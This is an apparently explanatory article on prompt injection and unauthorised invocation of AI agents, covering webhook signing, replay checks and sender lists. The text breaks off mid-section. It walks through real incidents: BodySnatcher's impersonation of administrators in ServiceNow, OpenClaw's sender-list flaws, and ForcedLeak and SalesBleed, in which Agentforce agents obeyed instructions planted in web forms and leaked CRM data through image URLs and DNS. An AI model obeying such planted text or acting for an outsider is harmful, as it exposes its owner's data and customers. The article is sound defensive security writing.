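# Prompt injection and unauthorised invocation through the forms, calendars and messages that start AI agents

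## What starts an agent, and whose orders it should follow

Prompt injection and unauthorised invocation are two ways for an outsider to misuse an AI agent. In a prompt injection, the outsider puts orders into text that the agent reads. In an unauthorised invocation, the outsider starts the agent without the right to do so, sometimes under someone else's identity. Both matter most when a web form, a calendar entry or a chat message can start the agent while nobody at the company that owns it is watching.

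An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as sending email or querying a database, and act on the results. The model produces only text. When that text includes a tool call, the surrounding software carries out the call and returns the result as text. This repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another call. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives a fuller definition, in which agents also keep state between turns and carry out multi-step plans. Tools matter most for the attacks in question because they allow a sentence to cause an email to be sent or a record to be changed.

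Everything the model reads in one run sits in its context window as a single sequence of text. The owner's saved instructions, known as the standing prompt, come first in every run, followed by any text supplied for that particular run and then the result of each tool call. Software can label the parts, but the labels are only more text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Database engines do separate them, so programmers could fix SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web page runs as a database command. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equally complete fix.

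### One run, from event to action

A trigger is the event that starts an agent's run. The trigger channel is the route it arrives by, such as a web form or a chat platform. The trigger payload is the text and fields that come with it, whether harmless or not.

A company might have a contact form on its website and an agent that handles the submissions. The agent can look up customers in the company's database, save a draft reply and post a summary to the staff chat. The owner has asked it, in the standing prompt, to do all three for every submission.

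1. A visitor types a name, an email address and a message, and presses the button.
2. The form service sends a webhook (an HTTP request that one service sends to another when an event happens) to the platform that hosts the agent. The payload holds the three fields.
3. The platform opens a new run and fills the context window with the standing prompt, followed by the payload.
4. The model produces a database call containing the visitor's email address. The platform runs the query with the company's credentials, and the customer record joins the context window.
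5. The model writes a reply, which waits as a draft for a member of staff to check and send, and a summary, which goes to the staff chat at once.

By the fourth step, the context window holds the owner's instructions, a stranger's message and a private record, one after the other. The stranger has already had some influence without writing any orders, because the email address in the form determines which record the agent fetches. Nothing so far has shown that the address belongs to the person who typed it.

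Commercial products follow much the same sequence. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* describes it for Copilot Studio, the company's tool for building agents. A trigger registers an event and sends a payload through a connector, and the agent then chooses among the actions its author has defined. Once the author publishes the agent, it reacts every time the event occurs.

### The kinds of trigger

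Most triggers are schedules, API calls or webhooks, platform events, or messages to the agent. For security, it is useful to ask who can set off each one. A schedule runs on the clock, so no outsider can set it off. Anyone with the right credential can make an API call, and anyone who learns the address of a webhook that requires no credential can call it. Outsiders can also cause some platform events. For example, any account holder can open an issue on a public code repository, and many calendars accept invitations from people their owner has never met. Anyone who can post in a channel the agent monitors can set off a message trigger.

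Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a well-documented instance. Anthropic now uses the name "scheduled task" for what it formerly called a routine: a saved prompt, together with code repositories and connections to other services, that runs in the cloud without anyone present. The old name survives in the web address, in the API and in some users' menus. The new one is slightly misleading, because a scheduled task does not need a schedule. It can have any mixture of three triggers:

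- a schedule, either recurring (hourly at most) or for one run at a set time;
- an API call to the task's own web address, with a secret token in the request;
- a GitHub event, such as a new pull request (a proposed change to the code) or a new release.

A single API request can start a run. The caller may add a free-text field of up to 65,536 characters, for example the body of an error alert. According to Anthropic's *Trigger a routine through the API*, the service does not parse that field, so structured data reaches the agent as a plain string. Each successful call opens a new session, and the interface has no way to mark a request as a repeat, so a webhook sender that retries can open several sessions for one event. The service accepts at most 30 starts per task per hour. The token works for one task only and gives no read access. Someone who steals it can therefore start that task and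 choose the free text, but cannot use the token to open the owner's account.

Scheduled tasks belong to an individual's account and act as that individual. Commits and pull requests carry the owner's GitHub name, and Slack messages go out from the owner's linked account. Anthropic includes all of the owner's connected services by default and advises removing those that the task does not need. If the owner of a public repository sets a task to run on new pull requests without a filter, a stranger who opens a pull request starts a run that acts under the owner's name and has access to the owner's connected services.

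Similarly, event triggers in Copilot Studio can use only the credentials of the agent's maker. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* warns that this might let people reach data and systems they aren't authorised to use. This limit may be removed, as Kiser's *Power Platform 2026 Release Wave 1* lists triggers that run with the end user's credentials among that release's additions. That would help when the person behind the event has an account, but a visitor to a public form has none, so the agent would still have to run under an identity belonging to the company.

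### Two separate questions

A principal is a person or system with the right to give the agent orders. Anthropic names itself, the operators who build on its API and the end users as the principals of its Claude models. OpenAI recognises instructions from itself, developers and users, and assigns each instruction an authority level to settle conflicts. In the contact-form company, the principals are the owner and perhaps the support staff. A visitor may reasonably expect an answer, but is not a principal and has no say in which tools the agent calls or whose records it reads.

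For any trigger, then, the owner has to settle whether this event may start a run, and also whether the text it carries may give orders. It is easy to treat these as one question, since in an ordinary chat with an assistant the same person does both. They come apart as soon as the agent serves one party and hears from another. All four combinations can occur at the contact-form company:

| | The text may give orders | The text may not give orders |
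|---|---|---|
| The event may start a run | A support manager asks the agent, in the staff chat, to redo a summary | A visitor submits the contact form |
| The event may not start a run | An outsider captures the manager's request and sends it in again a week later | An outsider finds the webhook address and posts invented submissions to it, with orders in the message field |

In the lower left cell, the manager wrote the order and had the right to give it, but she gave it only once and did not authorise the second run. Reading the text more carefully would not reveal the problem. Similarly, when a thief calls a Claude Code task and leaves the free-text field empty, the run contains only the owner's orders, but the thief chose when it happened.

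The contact form belongs in the upper right cell, where most of the difficulty lies. The company wants strangers to start runs through it. Signatures and sender checks can show that a submission came through the form, but a genuine submission can still contain an attacker's orders.

A flaw in the version of Claude Code that runs inside GitHub's automation shows that a system can check who triggered an event and still trust text written by someone else. The Hacker News (2026) described an attacker who could edit issues in a repository but had no permission to start the agent. The attacker waited until a trusted user's issue had started a run, then edited the issue before the agent read it. The agent received the attacker's text as trusted input.

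In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) state the general principle that permission to publish content an agent reads does not imply authority to direct the agent. In their simulations, a seller controlled only the text attached to its own product and used it to steer a shopper's otherwise honest assistant. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the share of simulated shoppers who approved the seller's product rose in all 18 combinations of environment and shopper model, by an average of 77.4 percentage points in the most affected environment. The shoppers were language models, so the figures do not carry over to people. The seller needed no extra permission and never saw the shopper's private data, because the assistant already had that data and used it to argue for the seller's product.

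Products differ in how they treat the payload. In Claude Code, the saved prompt is the run's assignment, while text from an API call arrives labelled as untrusted. Anthropic does not count the saved prompt as the owner's live consent to an action during the run, because its presence proves only that an authorised session stored it earlier. Copilot Studio is designed to take instructions from the payload. Microsoft recommends that makers with several triggers write specific instructions into each payload, and the default payload for a new database row is a short instruction to use the row's content. The agent therefore receives the maker's instruction and the words of whoever filled in the row as one message. No single rule about whether to follow instructions fits the whole payload, so the agent has to work out where the maker's part ends.

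### Injection, direct and indirect

David C dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022 and attributes the problem to developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content and rely on the model to keep the two apart. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model, usually to get around its restrictions or make it reveal its hidden instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions, called injected instructions, in content that an agent will read while serving someone else.

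Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that an outsider with no access to a conversation could take control of it by planting text where the model would later retrieve it. Earlier research, they observed, had assumed that the attacker was the user. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. In one case, hidden instructions on a web page affected the chat assistant in the viewer's browser sidebar. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's program.

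A malicious contact-form submission counts as indirect prompt injection, even though the attacker's text goes almost straight to the agent. The agent is working for the company, not the visitor, and the harm falls on the company or its other customers. In David C's example, which has the same structure, a job applicant hides an order in a CV, and the recruiter's screening system treats it as an instruction to approve the applicant.

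### The confused deputy

Security engineers called the underlying fault the "confused deputy" problem long before language models existed. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article about an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler that any customer could run, and customers could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to that directory and let it overwrite the bills.

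Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the engineers who installed it, and could not show which one it was using for a given write. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone added the extra permission. The contact-form agent can go wrong in the same way. While it only drafts replies, an injected instruction can produce little worse than a strange draft, but once the owner connects the customer database, the same instruction can use the company's authority to read every record.

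Tymshare first let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but this became unwieldy once programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A customer without permission for the billing file would have had no such reference to pass on. David C thinks language models are hard to fix this way and calls them "inherently confusable", because a model's request for a record comes out of the whole context window and doesn't show whose words prompted it. That is a good argument against expecting the model to tell the authorities apart, but a weaker one against relying on the software around the model, which can still refuse a call.

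Chu's survey of 116 papers reaches a related diagnosis, tracing every tool-layer attack it covers to one cause, "principal trust inversion". The phrase fits what happened at Tymshare, where a request from someone without authority succeeded by using someone else's. Such a uniform result calls for a little caution, because one author sorted the papers and nobody independently checked the sorting.

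### Text that starts a run and text that waits for one

Planted text can reach an agent in two ways that call for different defences. Greshake and colleagues distinguished active delivery, such as an email that an automated assistant processes on arrival, from passive delivery, in which the text sits on a web page or in a document until someone's query retrieves it.

An attack on Cline, an open-source coding tool, shows what active delivery can do. Cline's makers had set up an agent to sort incoming issues, and it started whenever any user opened one (Willison, 2026). Its prompt included the issue's title, and it could run commands. In *Clinejection*, the researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) found that anyone with a GitHub account could exploit the agent between 21 December 2025 and 9 February 2026. The Hacker News reports that attackers did so in February, stealing a token for publishing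 Cline's software and releasing an unauthorised version. They needed no unauthorised invocation, because anyone could open an issue and so choose both when the agent started and what text it received.

With passive delivery, the attacker writes the instruction but does not control when an agent reads it. An instruction in a calendar invitation may sit unread for days, until the calendar's owner asks an assistant what is on for the afternoon. That question triggers the attack, and it would pass any identity check because it comes from a principal in the principal's own session. Many published attacks labelled "zero-click" are of this type. The label is accurate in that the victim never opens a link or a file, but it can suggest that the attack runs by itself, when it starts only after the victim asks a suitable question.

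Scheduled runs fall in between. Anthropic suggests, for example, scheduling a nightly run that reads every issue opened since the last one, applies labels and assigns the work. No outsider can start that run and no user has to ask for it, but an instruction planted in an issue at noon will be in the context window that night. Checking what triggered the run would not catch the instruction, because the schedule triggered it.

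## Starting an agent without permission, and how to authenticate a trigger

An attacker who can start an agent under an administrator's name doesn't need to plant instructions anywhere. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found a flaw that allowed this in ServiceNow, which large organisations use for IT support and other internal requests. AppOmni called the flaw BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420). An outsider with no ServiceNow account could run an organisation's agents as one of its users with only that user's email address and a secret that was identical for every customer.

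### How BodySnatcher worked

ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, takes messages from outside tools such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. Each tool connects through a stored configuration called a provider. The provider first checks a fixed secret that the tool sends to show it may connect. It then links the person using the tool to a ServiceNow account, so the chatbot works with that person's permissions.

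When ServiceNow extended Virtual Agent from scripted conversations to AI agents, it added new providers with a weakness in each check. They used the same secret for every customer, so anyone who learned it could connect to any customer where these providers were active. They also linked a caller to an account by email address alone. A caller who had the secret and supplied an administrator's address was treated as that administrator for the rest of the conversation. This route bypassed the organisation's single sign-on and multi-factor authentication.

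AppOmni considers these two faults fairly minor on their own. Virtual Agent's older conversations follow fixed scripts, and the most Costello could do with them was send a support worker a message that seemed to come from an administrator. The agents made the flaw critical. Costello found an internal workflow that would start any active agent the impersonated user had permission to run, even one the customer had never made available in a chat. ServiceNow also shipped an example agent that could create records in any table and had the same identifier at every customer. In Costello's demonstration, this agent created a user account and gave it the administrator role. Costello then set a password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in.

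ServiceNow had set the example agent's record-creating tool to require confirmation before each action. The confirmation requests went to a preset address where an attacker could not read them, but Costello waited eight to ten seconds and sent an approval without seeing them. The platform accepted it because it had misidentified him as the administrator.

Costello gave the agent a plain order through a route meant for orders, and nothing the agent received showed that the order came from anyone but the administrator. None of this is prompt injection, so a model that ignored every planted instruction would still have carried out the order.

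AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the providers' secrets and removing the example agent. It updated most of the installations it hosts and, as The Hacker News reported, gave patches to customers who run their own. The flaw became public in January 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official vulnerability record, lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News and Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) both reported no known exploitation at the time, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation in the record. This is a little less reassuring than it would be for other flaws, because the platform would have attributed an attacker's actions to a real user.

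AppOmni describes ServiceNow's changes as "point-in-time fixes". Customers can still build powerful agents and set up providers that link accounts by email address alone. AppOmni does not say whether each customer now has a different secret. If customers still share one, it could leak just as the old one could. AppOmni mainly recommends requiring multi-factor authentication when a provider links a caller to an account, which would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage. The script that does the linking must carry out the challenge, so changing the provider's setting alone is not enough. AppOmni also advises customers to switch off unused agents, because Costello's route worked for any active agent. The company, which sells security software for ServiceNow, calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found to date. The official score supports calling it severe but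 does not establish that ranking.

### OpenClaw and its sender lists

ServiceNow's problem came from one group of providers. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. It takes messages from at least 15 platforms, and its developers wrote the code for each one separately. OpenClaw can run commands, change files and operate a web browser. It also keeps a memory between sessions, so planted text can persist. It first appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, and after two name changes it gained more than 100,000 GitHub stars within weeks.

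*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Advisories are public notices that describe a vulnerability and usually its fix. Of these, 119 concern the messaging interface, where OpenClaw checks who sent a message before handing it to the agent. Only the gateway, the central program that connects OpenClaw's parts, has more, with 121. Another 39 concern the container that is supposed to confine the agent. The advisories record flaws that people found, not attacks, and their number depends on how hard people looked. The total more than doubled between the February snapshot and mid-April as more researchers joined in, so 119 messaging advisories do not show that OpenClaw is less secure than a less popular agent with ten.

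Suwansathit and colleagues closely examined 35 messaging advisories from the February snapshot of 190 advisories. In 13 of them, OpenClaw checked senders against a list using names that people can change. Another 10 describe webhook checks that failed or never ran, and 12 describe connections that leaked credentials or passed injected text to the agent. The other 84 messaging advisories arrived later, and nobody has shown that they divide in the same proportions.

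A flaw in OpenClaw's connection to Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, is a simple example of trusting a name that users can change. Each Nextcloud account has a permanent ID and a display name, which its user can change. OpenClaw compared both with the owner's list of people allowed to message the agent. If the list included the ID "alice", any other user on the same server could change their display name to "alice" and reach the agent. OSV's *GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw 9.3, the same as BodySnatcher, although it affected only people who had installed an optional plugin. The developers fixed it by deleting the comparison with the display name. They had already known about that comparison, and Suwansathit and colleagues note that the developers' automated tests confirmed that it worked.

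Telegram gives every account a permanent number. Users can also choose a username, which someone else can claim if they give it up. OpenClaw accepted either on its list of allowed users, so an attacker could get in by claiming a username that a listed person had given up. Because the attacker had to find such a username or wait for one, OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026) rates the flaw as medium. OpenClaw now accepts only the numbers. That change would have locked out people listed by username, so the developers added a repair tool that looks up the number behind each listed username on Telegram and stores it instead. If someone else has already claimed the username, the tool stores that person's number.

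Similar mistakes kept appearing. OpenClaw simplified Discord names before comparing them, which could make two different names match, according to GitLab's *GHSA-4cqv-h74h-93j4* (2026). In July 2026, five months after the Nextcloud Talk advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) reported that the sender list for Slack could also match changeable display names. On the same day, GitLab's *GHSA-w5ww-7chg-mxcq* (2026) described a different fault, in which pressing a button in a Telegram message could bypass the list of people allowed to give commands. Similarly, in BodySnatcher, ServiceNow's official interface for agents required an account, but the chatbot's interface gave access to the same agents without one.

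Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the repetition to OpenClaw's structure. Each developer read one platform's documentation and chose which field to trust, and they argue that a single shared identity check would have prevented all 13 cases. The Slack advisory supports their argument, since fixing Nextcloud Talk and Telegram did not fix Slack. A mistake in a shared check would affect every platform at once, but developers would have only one piece of code to review.

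### Signed webhooks, step by step

A list of permanent IDs protects the agent only if the event came from the platform. Anyone who finds a webhook's address can send it a request and write any sender ID into the body. To prevent this, the platform signs each request with a secret it shares with the receiver. Slack's method works as follows.

1. Slack creates a random secret for the app and shows it to the app's owner, who stores it on the receiving server. The secret does not travel with later requests.
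2. When an event happens, Slack joins a version number, the time and the body of the request into one string, with colons between them. It computes a code from that string and the secret, and sends the code and the time in the request's headers.
3. The receiver compares the time with its own clock and rejects the request if they differ by more than five minutes.
4. The receiver computes the code itself, from its copy of the secret and the body exactly as it arrived, and compares the result with the code in the header.
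5. The receiver checks whether it has already handled this request. Slack's instructions do not include this step, so the receiver has to add it.

The code in the second step is an HMAC-SHA256. SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns text of any length into a 256-bit number, normally written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing one letter of the text gives an unrelated number, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the number to the text. HMAC is a way of mixing a secret into the hash:

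HMAC(k, m) = H((k ⊕ opad) ‖ H((k ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here H is SHA-256, k is the secret padded to 64 bytes, m is the message, opad and ipad are two fixed constants, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. The double hash guards against a weakness in SHA-256. If the code were a single hash of the secret followed by the message, an attacker who had seen one valid code could compute a valid code for a longer message without knowing the secret.

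Slack gives an example in which a user named "roadrunner", with the ID U2CERLKJA, types a command. The timestamp is 1531420618, which is 18:36:58 UTC on 12 July 2018, so the string to sign begins `v0:1531420618:token=xyzz0Wb` and continues with the rest of the body. With the example's secret, the code begins a2114d57 and ends 69b503. If someone changed the user ID in the body to an administrator's, or changed the timestamp to make an old request look recent, the receiver would compute a different code and reject the request. Someone who sent the same request again unaltered would succeed until 18:41:58.

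GitHub's *Validating webhook deliveries* has a shorter example that anyone can check with a few lines of code. The secret "It's a Secret to Everybody" and the payload "Hello, World!" give a code that begins 757107ea and ends 3e17. GitHub signs only the payload, without a timestamp, so an old delivery stays valid as long as the secret does. To reject repeats, a receiver must check its own records.

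The comparison in the fourth step has to take the same time whether or not the codes match. An ordinary comparison stops at the first character that differs, so an attacker who can measure small differences in response time may be able to work out the correct code one character at a time. GitHub recommends library functions that avoid this.

In several of OpenClaw's failures, the signature check did not run. OpenClaw can answer telephone calls through services such as Twilio and Telnyx. OSV's *GHSA-c37p-4qqg-3p76* (2026) describes a setting, off by default and intended for developers testing on their own machines, that made OpenClaw accept Twilio requests without a valid signature. If an owner turned it on and the address receiving the requests was public, outsiders could forge events or flood the agent with them. Miggo's *CVE-2026-26319* explains that the Telnyx code could accept unsigned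 requests when the owner had not supplied the key needed to verify signatures.

### Rejecting repeats

A five-minute time limit would stop an outsider who captures a support manager's request to the contact-form agent and resends it a week later, but not one who resends it within the five minutes. To catch the faster resend, the receiver needs a record of the requests it has handled. If the signature covers the request's timestamp, the receiver can delete each entry once the limit has passed.

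Nextcloud Talk signs the request body together with a random value. OpenClaw checked the signature correctly but kept no lasting record of past requests. According to GitLab's *GHSA-r9q5-c7qc-p26w* (2026), someone could resend a captured request after OpenClaw restarted, and OpenClaw would process it again. The developers added a permanent record for each account, and Positive Technologies' *Openclaw · Openclaw · CVE-2026-28449* notes that OpenClaw now checks this record before acting on a message.

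A receiver that checks for repeated requests can still miss them if an attacker can change what it uses to recognise a request without making the signature invalid. OpenClaw had this flaw with three telephone services. For Twilio, it identified each request by a header that the signature did not cover, so an attacker could change that header and resend the rest, as GitLab's *GHSA-gcj7-r3hg-m7w6* (2026) reports. For Telnyx, an attacker could write the same signature in a different encoding, according to GitLab's *GHSA-37v6-fxx8-xjmx* (2026). For Plivo, OpenClaw put the parameters in the web address into a standard order before checking the signature, but looked for repeats using the address as it arrived. OSV's *CVE-2026-41395* (2026) explains that reordering the parameters was enough to make an old request look new. A receiver can avoid this flaw by computing the identifier only from content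 that the signature covers, after putting that content into one standard form.

A record of past requests also prevents duplicate runs when an honest sender retries. Claude Code's task interface cannot detect retries, so a company that connects a webhook to it has to filter out repeats before calling it.

### Tokens, sender IDs, pairing codes and rate limits

Signing is one of several checks an owner can place in front of an agent. Most owners will need more than one, because each leaves a different gap.

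| Check | What a pass shows | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer token | The caller has the secret | Anyone who has stolen the token |
| Signed webhook | The service sent exactly this body, within the time limit if the signature covers the time | Whatever the service's users wrote in it |
| List of permanent sender IDs | The platform attributes the message to a listed account | Someone who has taken over that account |
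| Pairing code | The owner has approved this sender | Anyone who persuades the owner to approve them |
| Rate limit | The caller has made few requests | An attack that needs few requests |

A bearer token is a secret that the caller includes in every request, so anyone who receives a misdirected request also receives the token. It is the simplest of these checks to set up. The token that starts a Claude Code task is a bearer token, as was the shared secret in BodySnatcher. Suwansathit and colleagues describe how a token could be exposed in OpenClaw. An agent's tool call could specify the gateway's address, and OpenClaw would connect to that address and send its token there. An attacker who got the agent to name the attacker's own server could then use the token to connect to the real gateway as an authorised operator. A signed request sent to the wrong server would have exposed one message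 and its code, but not the secret. Slack used to rely on a fixed token in each request but now tells developers to use only signatures.

A stolen token does less harm when it grants little access, as with Claude Code's single-task token. OpenClaw's token gave whoever held it an operator's access to the whole system.

Sender lists control who may message an agent, but usually not what each person may have it do. OpenClaw warns in its documentation that if several people can message one agent, each of them can direct it to use the same permissions. Keeping their conversations separate protects their privacy but doesn't give them different permissions. At the contact-form company, a temporary worker who may ask for a summary could also ask for every customer record, unless the company adds a separate authorisation check on what each sender's runs can do.

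Pairing codes let an owner add people to a sender list. When an unknown person messages an agent that uses them, OpenClaw replies with an eight-character code and does not process the message until the owner approves that code. The code expires after an hour. It only lets the owner match a request to a person, and it is not a password, since OpenClaw gives it to anyone who writes. The owner should therefore get the code from that person by some other route before approving it. The first approval needs particular care because, if the agent has no owner on record, OpenClaw makes the first approved sender the owner for privileged commands. OpenClaw also allows only three pending requests on each messaging platform by default. This limit prevents a flood of requests, but it also means three strangers can fill the queue and keep a legitimate person waiting for up to an hour.

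Rate limits don't identify anyone, but they prevent an outsider from running up a large bill or burying real events under false ones. Anthropic's hourly limit on starts would do that. Such a limit would not have stopped BodySnatcher, in which Costello needed only three requests to the agent to create an administrator.

### What is possible for public forms and email

A public form cannot have a list of permitted senders, because the company wants to hear from people it doesn't know. The form service can still sign its webhooks, so nobody can bypass the form and send fake submissions straight to the agent. Limits on submissions from one network address, and puzzles that are hard for bots, make bulk abuse slower and more expensive.

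The company can also check the email address that the visitor types, since that address determines whose record the agent fetches. BodySnatcher's providers treated knowing an address as evidence of owning it. The company could avoid that mistake by emailing a link to the address and fetching the record only after someone clicks it, which would show that the visitor can read the customer's mail. New enquirers could still write in, since the agent can answer general questions without opening a record.

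The sender's software supplies the address on an email's "From" line, so a list of permitted addresses gives no protection unless the receiving server verifies the sender's address. Three standards help it verify the domain, the part after the @ sign. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending domain signs the body and some of the headers. DMARC requires that a domain that passed either check match the domain on the "From" line, and lets the domain's owner ask other servers to reject mail that fails.

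A DMARC pass shows that a message came from the domain's own mail system or from a service the domain has authorised. It does not show which person wrote the message, and an attacker can register a new domain and pass with that. For an agent that takes orders by email, it is reasonable to require both a DMARC pass and an exact address on the owner's list, and to treat all other mail as mail from a stranger. Some legitimate mail will fail because mailing lists and forwarding services can break SPF and DKIM.

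### Why a verified sender does not make the content safe

Suppose that a message has passed every check that applies to it. It may seem that the agent can now follow whatever the message tells it to do. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The checks establish which account sent the event.
2. That account belongs to a principal.
3. The principal was in control of the account at the time.
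4. The principal wrote all of the text in the event.
5. The principal meant the text as an order to the agent.

Authentication establishes the first premise, and a well-kept sender list establishes the second. Multi-factor authentication makes the third more likely, but no check on the sender provides evidence for the last two.

A forwarded message breaks the fourth premise. When a support manager forwards a customer's complaint to the agent and asks for a summary, the event comes from the manager's account, which the manager controls, but the customer wrote most of the text. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes an attack hidden in a "Good morning" message that someone forwards on WhatsApp or Signal. The encryption in those apps does not prevent this, because the agent has to read the decrypted text.

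Forwarding a message does not by itself order the agent to do what the message asks. If a manager forwards a customer's request and adds "please do what this customer asks", she has ordered the agent to carry it out, at least within reason, but the order comes from the sentence she added. The fifth premise can fail even when the principal wrote every word. A manager might paste in an old email in which she told a colleague to delete some records, and ask what date the email mentions, without wanting the agent to delete anything.

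When an account is hijacked, the third premise is false, though the others may all seem to hold. The permanent ID is correct because it belongs to the account, not to the person using it. The attacker's words arrive as the principal's own message, so this is unauthorised invocation. Separating instructions from data would not help, because the system has good reason to treat this sender's text as instructions. The owner can limit the harm by restricting what any one account may order and by requiring confirmation of serious actions through a separate route. ServiceNow's confirmation step failed because Costello could answer it in the same conversation he had already taken over.

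Signed events are the most deceptive of these cases because the signature is valid. When someone posts in a Slack channel, Slack signs the request that reports the post. The signature shows that Slack sent the report, but Slack is not a principal. The event also includes the poster's ID, but the poster may be anyone with permission to post in the channel. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw had passed the contents of Slack events to the agent without filtering them. In a separate flaw, it added information about the Slack channel to the system prompt, alongside the owner's instructions. GitHub likewise signs the event that reports a new issue, including a title that any account holder could have written. The attack on Cline used such a title, and verifying GitHub's signature would only have confirmed that the attacker's text had arrived unaltered.

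A system can correctly check where a message came from and still get its origin wrong later if it doesn't keep the result. OpenClaw lets one agent session send a message to another, and it used to store that message as though a user had typed it. An attacker who had influenced the first session could then give the second one orders that appeared to come from its user. OpenClaw now labels each message as coming from an outside user, another session or the system itself.

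Authentication still makes attacks considerably harder when few people are allowed to start an agent, because an outsider must take over one of their accounts or get one of them to pass malicious text to the agent.

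## Instructions planted in web forms

Anyone can submit text through a public web form. The text usually goes into a database alongside records written by staff, and an agent later reads it with the company's privileges. By then, there may be little to show that the text came from outside the company.

The best-documented cases involve sales forms. Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to track customers and sales. Its Web-to-Lead feature turns each submission of a public form into a "lead", the record of a possible customer. Salesforce also sells Agentforce, a platform for building agents that can read those records. Between September 2025 and September 2026, three security companies separately showed how a stranger could use a lead form to extract CRM data through Agentforce.

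### ForcedLeak

Noma Security disclosed the earliest of these attacks, ForcedLeak, on 25 September 2025. Its researchers began by looking for a form field long enough to hold instructions. Noma's full report, which the forum user Nytro (2025) reposted in *ForcedLeak*, gives the limits as 40 characters for the first name and the company, 80 for the last name and the email address, and 42,000 for the Description field, where visitors explain what they want. Noma considered only the Description field suitable.

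Submitting the form stored the planted text in the lead's record, but Agentforce did not start until an employee asked it about the lead. In Noma's test, the employee asked the agent to check the lead, answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. This ordinary request helped the attacker a good deal, because one of the lead's questions was what email addresses the company's other leads had. A human assistant would probably have assumed that the employee meant questions about the company's products. Noma describes the employee's request as its final, optimised wording and gives no results for a narrower one, such as a summary of the lead.

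The agent queried the CRM and found the leads' email addresses. Following the planted instructions, it ended its answer with an image and put the email addresses in the image's web address, which pointed to Noma's server. A browser loads an image by sending a request that includes the image's web address, so when the answer appeared on the employee's screen, the browser sent the email addresses to that server.

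Salesforce had a defence against this called a Content Security Policy, which is a web page's list of the domains from which the browser may load images and other content. One domain on Salesforce's list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. According to Noma, the data could not have left without this step. That claim may be too strong, because the list also allowed every address under amazonaws.com, where any customer of Amazon's cloud service can host files and log who requests them.

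The attack depended on three separate faults:

- The agent followed instructions in a record that a stranger had written.
- The agent could look up every lead's email address while working on a single lead.
- The employee's browser could send data to a domain that Salesforce no longer controlled.

Salesforce addressed the fault in the browser's list. It recovered the domain and, on 8 September 2025, began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its agents' output, as Martin (2025) reports in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*. Salesforce described this as protection "after a successful prompt injection" in an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025). It did not claim that its agents would stop following planted instructions, and it announced no new limit on which leads an agent could look up.

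PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains how the control works in the Agentforce chat window. Before an answer reaches the browser, Salesforce replaces any web address that is not on the trusted list with a placeholder. This blocks images that carry data out, as well as links to fake login pages. It does not stop an agent from sending data out by calling a tool.

Salesforce's *Security Advisories* show that the company had also changed ten standard agent actions in August 2025, including resetting a password and cancelling an order, so that a person must confirm them. ForcedLeak used none of these actions. The agent only read records and wrote an answer, and the employee who had asked for it had no chance to stop the image from loading.

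### SalesBleed, a year later

In September 2026, Zenity Labs disclosed an attack it called SalesBleed, which got around the list of trusted addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* describes how the attack again used Web-to-Lead forms to plant instructions. When an agent processed the record during routine work, it followed the instructions and looked up company names and deal sizes.

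Zenity got the data out through DNS, the system that computers use to find the network address behind a domain name. When a computer looks up an unfamiliar name, its request has to reach a server that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns the domain can therefore receive data written into the name, even if no image or page loads. Zenity told Salesforce about the flaw in June, and Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August. The fix again blocked the route the data took out. Zenity pointed out that an attacker could have used the planted text to request anything the agent's query tool could reach.

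### A form that reached an email agent

*Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP* describes an attack on a sales workflow that PromptArmor built itself. PromptArmor, which sells a service that monitors the AI in other companies' products, used Agent Builder, an OpenAI tool for assembling agents with little or no code, about a week after the tool's release. The workflow ran three agents in sequence. The first read submissions to a Google Form, and the second fetched recent leads and contacts from Salesforce. The third received everything the other two had collected, and it could send email through Gmail and create Salesforce records.

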